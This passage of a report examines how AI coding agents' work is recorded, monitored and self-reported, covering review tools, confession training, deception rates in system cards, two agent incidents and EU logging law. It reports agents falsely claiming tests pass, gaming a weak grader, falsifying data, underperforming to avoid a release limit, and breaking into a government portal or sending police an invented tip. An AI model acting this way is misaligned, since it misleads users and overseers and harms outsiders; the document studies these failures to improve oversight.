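The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, it saw the changes but considered them normal. For example, when a script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, Claude Code thought this was part of releasing the software.

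Zhong and colleagues count those three as correctable by the user, because the changes were still waiting for approval. But no users took part, and a busy developer might accept a deletion that the agent had already judged normal. The test projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easy to spot.

On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded about as often with YoloFS (99%) as without it (98%), and interrupted the user 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9. Much of this reduction comes from replacing approvals during the work with one review at the end. The researchers did not measure how long that review would take or how carefully people would do it.

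### Maps of the changed code

*Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that draws a program's main parts and the connections between them, which a list of changed files doesn't show. The tool highlights what the agent has added, changed or removed, and developers can zoom in from the whole system to a single component.

Twelve developers used Rasoi on their own projects for a week. One had asked an agent to make an app "more robust" and noticed a "-1" in Rasoi's summary of changes. The agent had removed a sound that warned users. Another had asked an agent to divide the code into modules but saw no new modules on the map. The program was broken when the developer ran it.

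Ten of the 12 participants reported more confidence in their own understanding of the code, while only two reported more trust in the agent. That would be a good combination if their understanding had improved, but Sahni and colleagues did not test whether it had, and they had no comparison group. Magentic-UI's redesigned display also made people more confident, including when they missed an error.

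Rasoi also relies on the coding agent to draw the map, so the map is partly a self-report. It revealed unwelcome facts in both of these cases, but an agent that wrongly reports creating a module could also draw that nonexistent module on the map.

*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having a separate model draw the map from the project's files. Each box represents something the software does and blinks while the agent reads or edits the corresponding files. The researchers randomly assigned eight developers to use the map and a chat window, and another eight to use only the chat window. Everyone completed three tasks that built on one another, then took a test about the code.

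| Median result | Map and chat | Chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the features they had built, out of 16 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Relationships between components, out of 18 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Exact locations in the code, out of 5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Extra minutes on later tasks, compared with the first | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| Trust in the agent, from 4 to 20 | 17 | 18 |

The map made almost no difference to the main test score. Developers who had it did better on relationships and worse on locations, but both differences could be due to chance. The clearest difference was that the chat-only group slowed down on the later tasks. This suggests that the map helped people use what they had learned earlier, but Chou and colleagues had not planned that comparison and made many others.

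Neither group understood the code well. When tested on features the agent had just built at their request, the typical participant earned less than 40% of the points, even though they could still look at the project while answering. Yet all 48 pieces of work had passed their tests. All eight developers with the map admitted accepting some changes without really checking them.

### Unrecorded actions and false alarms

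Each of these tools is limited by what its records cover. YoloFS covers only files, so it would not have stopped the agent that deleted PocketOS's data at its hosting provider. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) warns that some actions leave no record outside the agent's own log, and recommends testing how complete a log is by comparing it with a record the agent does not write. The online shop, for example, could compare the refunds in its log with the payment company's records. If the company lists three and the log lists two, the log is incomplete.

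An incomplete log is a particular problem for claims such as "I changed nothing else". Ghosh's system can't prove that an agent did not do something, because the sender chooses which records to attach. A file system that records every change can support such a claim about files, but not about emails or refunds.

False alarms also take up the reviewer's time. Sun and colleagues gave three monitors 50 SWE-chat sessions with a decision worth raising and 50 without one. Using the graph, GLM-5.3 raised an alert in 54% of the sessions that needed one and 16% of those that did not, while GPT-5.6 Luna raised one in 94% and 84%, respectively.

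In ordinary work, fewer sessions are likely to need an alert. If 10 in every 100 sessions needed one, GLM-5.3 would raise about 20 alerts, only five of them justified, and would miss the other five sessions that needed an alert. Luna would find nine of the ten but raise 85 alerts, so the developer would have to look at nearly every session anyway.

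## Training models to report their own work accurately

Model developers are trying to train agents to report their work accurately, which would leave fewer errors for checking tools to catch. However, training may also cause some of the false reports.

### How a grader can reward a false report

Leading models learn part of their behaviour through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests, a second language model, or both.

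Suppose the repair to the online shop is a training task, and the grader sees only the agent's final message. Two attempts produce the same code. One ends, "I changed the delivery charge but couldn't run the full tests," and the other ends, "Done, all tests pass." The second will probably score higher, even if the agent never ran the tests. A grader that runs the tests itself would catch faulty code. But if the code works, both attempts get full marks, and nothing discourages the agent from falsely claiming that it ran the tests.

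*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment that deliberately produced this effect. A model had to write sentences with set numbers of words, and its grader was a weaker model that was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence, such as "(12)", even when the true count was different. These labels fooled the grader, which got worse at spotting failures as training went on. The experiment is direct evidence that a fallible grader can teach a model to make false claims about its own work.

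Coding agents may write "all tests pass" for the same reason, but this is less certain. They might also pick up the phrase from the human-written text they first learn from, where it usually follows a description of finished work. Researchers could test this by measuring how often a model makes false reports at several stages of one training run. If false reports became more common during reinforcement learning, the grader would be the more likely cause.

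### A second report with its own reward

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents a possible remedy, tested on a version of the GPT-5 Thinking model. It works in three steps:

1. The model answers the user, and a grader scores the answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety and other qualities.
2. The software then asks the model for a "confession". The model lists everything the answer should have achieved, including requirements the user left unstated. It assesses whether the answer met each one, and adds any uncertainties or difficult judgements.
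3. A separate grader scores the confession on whether the list is complete, the assessment accurate and the uncertainties covered. This score has no effect on the score for the answer.

Barak and colleagues explain the reasoning with a hard programming task. The model has a 10% chance of writing code that passes the tests and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating is the better strategy. If the model can also fool the confession's grader half the time, but that grader accepts an accurate confession 90% of the time, then confessing accurately is the better strategy for the confession.

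| What the model does | Chance of reward for the answer | Chance of reward for the confession |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats and denies it | 50% | 50% |
| Cheats and admits it | 50% | 90% |
| Tries to solve the task and reports accurately | 10% | 90% |

The model does best by cheating and admitting it, so the method exposes cheating without discouraging it, as OpenAI acknowledges.

Admitting to cheating earns more than denying it only if the developer keeps the two rewards separate. If the developer withheld the answer's reward whenever the model admitted cheating, an admission would earn an average of 0.9 (0 for the answer plus 0.9 for the admission), while a denial would earn 1.0 (0.5 for the answer plus 0.5 for the denial). The model would then learn to deny cheating. Denial would also earn more if the grader accepted accurate admissions less than half the time. Barak and colleagues expect the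 grader to accept them more often than that, because confirming one specific fault is easier than searching a whole answer for faults.

The word-count experiment supports them. The same weak model graded the confessions, yet they became more accurate during training. By the end, the model being trained reported nearly all of its failures to meet the word counts.

### What the confessions missed

OpenAI also tested the trained model on tasks that were unlike those in its training and were designed to provoke cheating, instruction-breaking, invented facts and scheming. On average, the model failed to comply and did not confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this as a share of all cases, including those in which the model followed its instructions, so the share of violations it failed to confess is higher. That share would be about 9% if the model broke instructions in half of the cases, and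 22% if it broke them in a fifth.

Almost all of these omissions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not recognised its mistake. This suggests that the model seldom hid violations it had recognised, but it also means that confessions are least reliable for the mistakes developers most need help finding. The agent that pushed its changes to the wrong repository, for example, might not have recognised its error and so might not have confessed it.

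In a follow-up, Barak and colleagues compare confessions from before and after a newer round of training. Training made little difference when the model had done nothing wrong, because its reports were already mostly accurate. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to list the misbehaviour as a failure instead of writing that it was unsure, as it often had before.

Confessions seemed to get worse in one test, in which the model was told that its developers would not release it if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, the model accurately reported giving wrong answers but left out that it had done so to stay below the limit.

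Another weakness is that a confession covers only the requirements the model identifies. An agent that treated the refund code as part of the job would not confess to changing it.

Barak and colleagues also want to know whether a model is better at confessing to its own actions than to another model's. The answer would help show whether a confession like the PocketOS agent's draws on anything beyond the text in the model's context.

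Developers can also look for misbehaviour in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In many of Barak and colleagues' tests, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read the chain of thought, though confessions improved the results in some. The comparison was somewhat unfair to confessions, because many of the tests measured whether a hint or bias had influenced the model rather than whether it had done anything wrong.

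Confessions may become more useful if the chain of thought becomes less informative. They worked even when the model had written no chain of thought, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information than its predecessor's. But the evidence for confessions so far comes from OpenAI's own researchers, whose original experiments used relatively little computation and data.

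### What developers' written rules ask for

A grader needs a standard of good behaviour, and several developers publish theirs. OpenAI's is the Model Spec. When it announced the confession method, the company said it wants models to follow the Model Spec and "truthfully report on their actions".

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) warns that an assistant may misunderstand its task, for instance by deleting things when a user asks it to "clean up my desktop". The document combines fixed rules with defaults that users, or developers who build on the model, can override. The distinction matters for self-reports because a default protects users less if a developer can switch it off. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the spec is "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly today".

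Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists honesty properties that Anthropic tests as part of adherence to the constitution. Three of them apply directly to the online shop:

- Truthfulness means "only asserting things believed to be true". The agent fails if it knows that two tests failed and reports that all passed.
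- Calibration means expressing the right amount of uncertainty. The agent fails if it guesses that the tests would pass and reports this as a result.
- Non-deception rules out creating a false impression, even with true statements. The agent fails if it ran only the delivery tests and words its report to suggest that it ran them all.

The company deploying a model can give it standing instructions, called a system prompt, that conflict with these standards. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was more likely than other recent Claude models to follow system prompts that asked it to make claims it knew were false.

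Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for AI models on 14 September 2026. In *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, Revell (2026) describes the code as aiming to keep people in meaningful control of advanced AI. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), it requires models to fail a task rather than work around the rules. This requirement could also reduce false claims of success, provided graders reward models for admitting failure. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it intends to guide development with a revised version from 2027.

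### False claims in the 2026 system cards

OpenAI uses a test called Coding Deception to count final messages that mislead the user about completed actions, checks, access to tools or work still running in the background. A simpler test gives the model a task that needs a search tool, makes the tool unavailable and counts the final messages that don't mention this.

For a third measurement, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to agents. It removed the last turn of each conversation and had the models write a new one, while another language model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then checked for any misbehaviour, including minor cases such as overstating confidence or success.

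Anthropic measures how often models write dishonest summaries of code. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's system card.

| What the developer counted | Newer model | Older model |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading final messages (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol: 4 times the newer model's rate |
| Misleading final messages, revised test (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol: nearly 8 times |
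| Misleading final messages, revised test (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna: more than 3 times |
| No mention of the missing search tool (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol: 10 times |
| Minor misbehaviour of any kind in simulated work (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra: 13.62% of tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 19.46% |
| Dishonest code summaries (Anthropic) | Claude Fable 5: 4.6% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 65.2% |

The newer model did better in every row, but the table can't show which company's models are more honest. Claude Fable 5's rate was about a fourteenth of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, while GPT-6 Astra's was a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The two companies used different tasks and started from different older models. A ratio also doesn't show how often a model misleads people, since a fall from 40% to 10% and a fall from 4% to 1% are both fourfold reductions.

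Even OpenAI's own ratios are hard to compare. GPT-6 Sol's eightfold improvement doesn't show that it is more honest than GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI had revised the test in between. On another test OpenAI revised at the same time, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 5% of the time on the original version and 7.3% on the new one.

OpenAI designed the Coding Deception tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions that discourage it in its products. It warns that the rates don't match those in ordinary use. The simulation is closer to ordinary work, but OpenAI says it judged misbehaviour from the models' chains of thought. Since GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals less, some of the apparent improvement may come from misbehaviour that the monitor failed to detect.

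Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol a simulated research task. GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When questioned afterwards, GPT-6 Astra sometimes repeated its false claims or withheld a correction. Apollo was cautious about the low rate because GPT-6 Astra's reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. Across Apollo's tests, this happened in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one.

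Tang and colleagues found a rising share of false reports in data that ends in April 2026. The newer models in the table appeared after that, so their improvements don't contradict the finding. Not every later model has been an improvement, however. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI dropped the release because the model did not meet its safety standards.

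GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relays a report in The New Stack that OpenAI's tests found the model twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen notes that the headline doesn't name the comparison model. If that was GPT-6 Astra and the test was similar to Coding Deception, GPT-6.2 Astra would still mislead users about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

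### Honest reports of unchecked work

Training for honesty can at best make a model report what it has reason to believe, which may still be wrong. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the agent's software may replace earlier messages with a summary. If that summary leaves out two failing tests, the agent may later report that all tests pass, having no sign that any failed. A confession would probably repeat the error, because the model would write it from the same shortened history.

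An agent may also pass on a claim it never checked, such as a subagent's report that the tests passed. The Royal Majesty's chief officer may likewise have believed his own report that the ship had passed a buoy, though he had seen it only on radar. A report is more useful if it includes the evidence for its claims. "The full tests passed before my last edit" is better than "all tests pass", because the developer then knows what to run again.

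## Late discoveries by organisations and the EU's logging rules

Companies that build AI models run agents in bulk to train and test the models. Unlike a developer who asks an agent to repair an online shop, they often have nobody waiting for any particular agent to finish. The software logs what each agent does, but weeks can pass before anyone reads the log. This happened at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, and in each case the people affected learned what an agent had done almost three months late.

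### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model used the form at 11:27 p.m. to report seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic acknowledging that the page gave no description of the killer.

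Anthropic had told the model not to open or log in to accounts, buy anything, give out personal details or send anything "destructive". It had not ruled out submitting forms. Most people would probably consider an invented witness statement destructive, but the model had to make that judgement itself.

The police and Anthropic both had a record of the tip. The police website stored it but marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September. Anthropic told the police on 7 October and published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days later. That account says the tip and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. The limited impact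 was partly luck, since a tip that reached a detective could have wasted time or drawn suspicion to an innocent person.

Anthropic had been searching its old transcripts for break-ins since at least July. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three cases in which Claude had gained access to outside systems without permission. That search missed some transcripts in which the model had internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January.

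Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. On 9 September, Anthropic announced that it had found no further cases as serious as the first four. The false tip came to light 19 days later. A search for break-ins could easily miss it, because anyone is allowed to fill in a public form.

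### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the safeguards usually applied to the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released by the Australian government to reconstruct what followed. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance, Medicare.

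The agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the portal's public page. It read program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only when it reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It began that review after a separate incident in July involving the AI company Hugging Face, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company did not write to Services Australia until 10 September. It later said it had wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed account. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

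OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. in an inbox for security tips from the public, which Services Australia checked once a day. Staff saw it the next afternoon, about 35 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. The warning was true, but it came in much as Claude's false tip did, through a channel where staff have to sort useful messages from many others.

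### Slow detection and slow notification

The Philadelphia police complained of a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident". Detecting and reporting are separate problems, and the two cases differ in how much of the delay came from each.

| | Philadelphia tip | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | 18 July | 19 June |
| The company found out | 28 September, 72 days later | By 12 August, at most 54 days later |
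| The company told those affected | 7 October, 9 days later | 10 September, at least 29 days later |
| Total | 81 days | 83 days |

Almost all of Anthropic's delay came before it detected the problem. OpenAI found its case sooner but then took at least three times as long as Anthropic to tell anyone outside the company. That delay was also riskier, because the flaw in the Medicare server was still there when Services Australia checked in September, and somebody else could have used it while OpenAI was finishing its investigation. The false tip in Anthropic's case was in a spam folder, where it was doing no further harm.

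A company can notify people sooner by deciding in advance whom to tell and setting a deadline. Detecting a problem sooner is harder, because a person or program has to check the right log soon after the event and recognise what is wrong. In both cases the log existed, and the company found the problem in a later search.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logging for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. It divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it professionally.

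Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help to identify risks or substantial changes to the system, or that help the provider and deployer monitor how it works. The Act lists specific log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. These systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

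Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that explain what the system can and can't do, how people should oversee it and, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret its logs.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to notice anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The law can require such a design, but experiments on agents' records suggest that people will still miss a lot.

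Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change that period.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and monitor the system. They must also keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the national authority without undue delay.

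Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, such as a death or major damage to property, to the authority. The report is normally due within 15 days of the provider becoming aware of the incident, and sooner in the most serious cases.

### Why many coding agents fall outside

These duties have not started yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment, education, credit and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts.

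Even then, these articles will not require logging for many coding agents. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose, and writing software is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. An agent that can delete a company's production database is therefore usually not classed as high-risk, even though a simple program that sorts job applications is.

If a developer uses a coding agent to build software that marks school exams, the exam marker is a high-risk system and has to keep logs, but the agent does not become high-risk because it wrote the software. The exam marker's provider has to document how it developed the system, which is a much looser duty than keeping a log of the agent's actions. A coding agent could itself become high-risk if a company used it for a listed purpose, such as evaluating employees' performance.

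There is a sensible case for drawing the line this way. The Act concentrates on people subject to decisions they can't easily challenge, such as job applicants. A business that buys a coding agent can insist on good logs in the contract or choose another product. But this doesn't help outsiders such as the Philadelphia police and Services Australia, who had no say in how the companies logged the agents that turned up on their websites.

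### The Philadelphia tip under the Act

The Act would not have applied to the false tip. The test reached a website in the United States, and an agent that tries out tasks on web pages has no listed purpose. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. But suppose an equivalent agent were high-risk and its owner complied fully. The log entry could still be more or less informative:

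| What the log records | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|
| At 11:27 p.m., the agent submitted a form successfully | It sent something somewhere |
| The website's address as well | The message went to a police tip site |
| The text of the message as well | The agent wrote as if it were a witness |
| The page the agent had read as well | There was no description for anyone to match |

Article 12 does not specify which of these is enough. The first would probably fall short, because it would hardly help anyone identify a risk. The third would be a reasonable minimum, since inventing a witness could lead police to suspect an innocent person. The log would need the fourth to show that the statement was baseless, rather than just odd for a computer program to make.

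The owner would then have to keep the entry until at least mid-January 2027. Anthropic found its own record on 28 September, well within that time, so a six-month rule would have preserved the evidence but would not have made anyone read it sooner. Article 14 requires that people be able to monitor the system, and Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor it, but neither sets a deadline for reviewing a given entry.

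The instructions for use could fill that gap. If the provider wrote "review every form sent to an outside website by the end of the day", Article 26 would require the deployer to do it. But providers have little reason to impose such work on their customers, and in Philadelphia one company was both provider and user.

The Act also would not have ensured that the police heard about the tip. Its warnings go to providers and authorities, not to whoever received an agent's message. A tip that stayed in a spam folder would almost certainly not count as a serious incident. Even if the 15-day limit had applied, Anthropic would have met it with six days to spare, despite taking 72 days to discover the tip, because the limit starts at discovery. Such a deadline can't make companies discover incidents sooner, and it slightly favours those that don't look very hard.

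### Identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) want governments, companies and the public to be able to find out where AI agents are working, what the agents are doing and who is responsible for them. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, they assess three measures that together could make this possible.

An agent identifier shows other people and programs that they are dealing with an agent. It could be a simple label on a web request, and it could also point to information about the underlying model and the company or user behind it. If Claude's message to the police tip form had carried an identifier, the website could have rejected it, or staff could have seen whom to ring. Identifiers would let people affected by an agent's actions discover a problem without waiting for the developer to tell them. But an agent that has just broken into a server may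 also send requests without a label, so the surrounding software would need to attach it. Somebody running a model on their own computer could remove that software.

An activity log records what the agent received and did, so that people can investigate afterwards. Chan and colleagues consider logs with different levels of detail, since investigators can learn more from a fuller log but it also intrudes further on the user. They also discuss who else could keep records, such as firms that rent out computing power or the services the agent uses, when no large company runs the agent.

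Real-time monitoring, the measure aimed most directly at late detection, checks an agent's activity as it happens and can stop it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

That classifier would probably have let the false tip through. Haiku's job included visiting web pages, so its internet access was expected and it didn't need to escape from anything. It would have been better to flag form submissions on live websites. Checking only government addresses ending in ".gov" would have missed PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, though.

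After finding the tip and the other cases, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring "reliably" caught such behaviour. This prevents further false tips from tests, but Anthropic may also learn less from them about how a model behaves online.

### The missing standard

The AI Act leaves many details of logging to technical standards. Companies don't have to follow them, but a company that follows an officially recognised European standard can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers.

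The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been writing a standard on logs, ISO/IEC 24970, *AI system logging*. It covers the events a system should be able to record and the information that should accompany them. In 2025 it reached the stage at which national bodies vote on a full draft. Meanwhile, the European committees working on standards for the AI Act itself were running late, and the European Commission gave the lack of standards as a main reason for postponing the Act's duties on high-risk systems.

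Software companies have meanwhile been developing their own log formats. OpenTelemetry, an open project for recording what software does, has conventions for logging calls to models and tools. A common format would help most when several companies each hold some of the records, as with PocketOS, whose agent, model and hosting came from three different businesses. An investigator could then line up the records by time and action, though the format would not determine who has to review them or when.

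### Privacy, cost and volume

A full action log can contain almost anything the agent handled. If the online shop's agent opens the customer database to investigate double charges, the log may include names, addresses and purchases. It may also include passwords, which makes it a target for theft. The log also records what the developer asked for, when they approved an action and how long they spent reading first. An employer could use a log kept for safety to rank its staff. Chan and colleagues take the privacy objection seriously, and add that detailed logs could give more power to the few companies or governments that hold them.

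The usual reply is to record less or keep the records for less time. A company could store the time, tool and destination of each action for six months but delete the contents after a few weeks, unless something had raised a concern. It could also strip out passwords, keep the log on its own computers and require a reason for opening it. OpenTelemetry's conventions similarly recommend that software leave out the text of prompts and answers unless someone chooses to record it.

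The false tip shows the drawbacks of these precautions. Times and destinations alone would have shown only that Claude sent a form to a police site. If Anthropic had deleted the text after 30 days, it could not have established in late September what its model had written, and the only copy would have been in a police spam folder. Deleting contents early is therefore much safer once a person or program has checked them.

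Checking at this scale takes a lot of time and money. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's first scan flagged. A person spending ten minutes on each would have needed around 900 working years. If an automatic reviewer wrongly flagged one in a thousand of them, people would have 9,200 false alarms to read, which would take one person most of a year at the same pace. OpenAI has told Australia that reviewing its agents' activity costs more than $500,000 a day, if the title of an article linked from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) is accurate.

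However, few organisations have anything like that volume, and they don't need to read everything. Most of an agent's actions only read or change things inside its own workspace. Those that reach outsiders, such as sending a form, an email or a payment, are fewer and easier to list automatically. Tools that pick out what to review can narrow the list further, though they can miss things, as Anthropic's first search did.

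A company also needs to check properly before it can reassure anyone. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic told Australian politicians at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with their government's systems. Without logs, Anthropic could only have guessed. How reliable the assurance is depends on which transcripts the review covered and what it was looking for.
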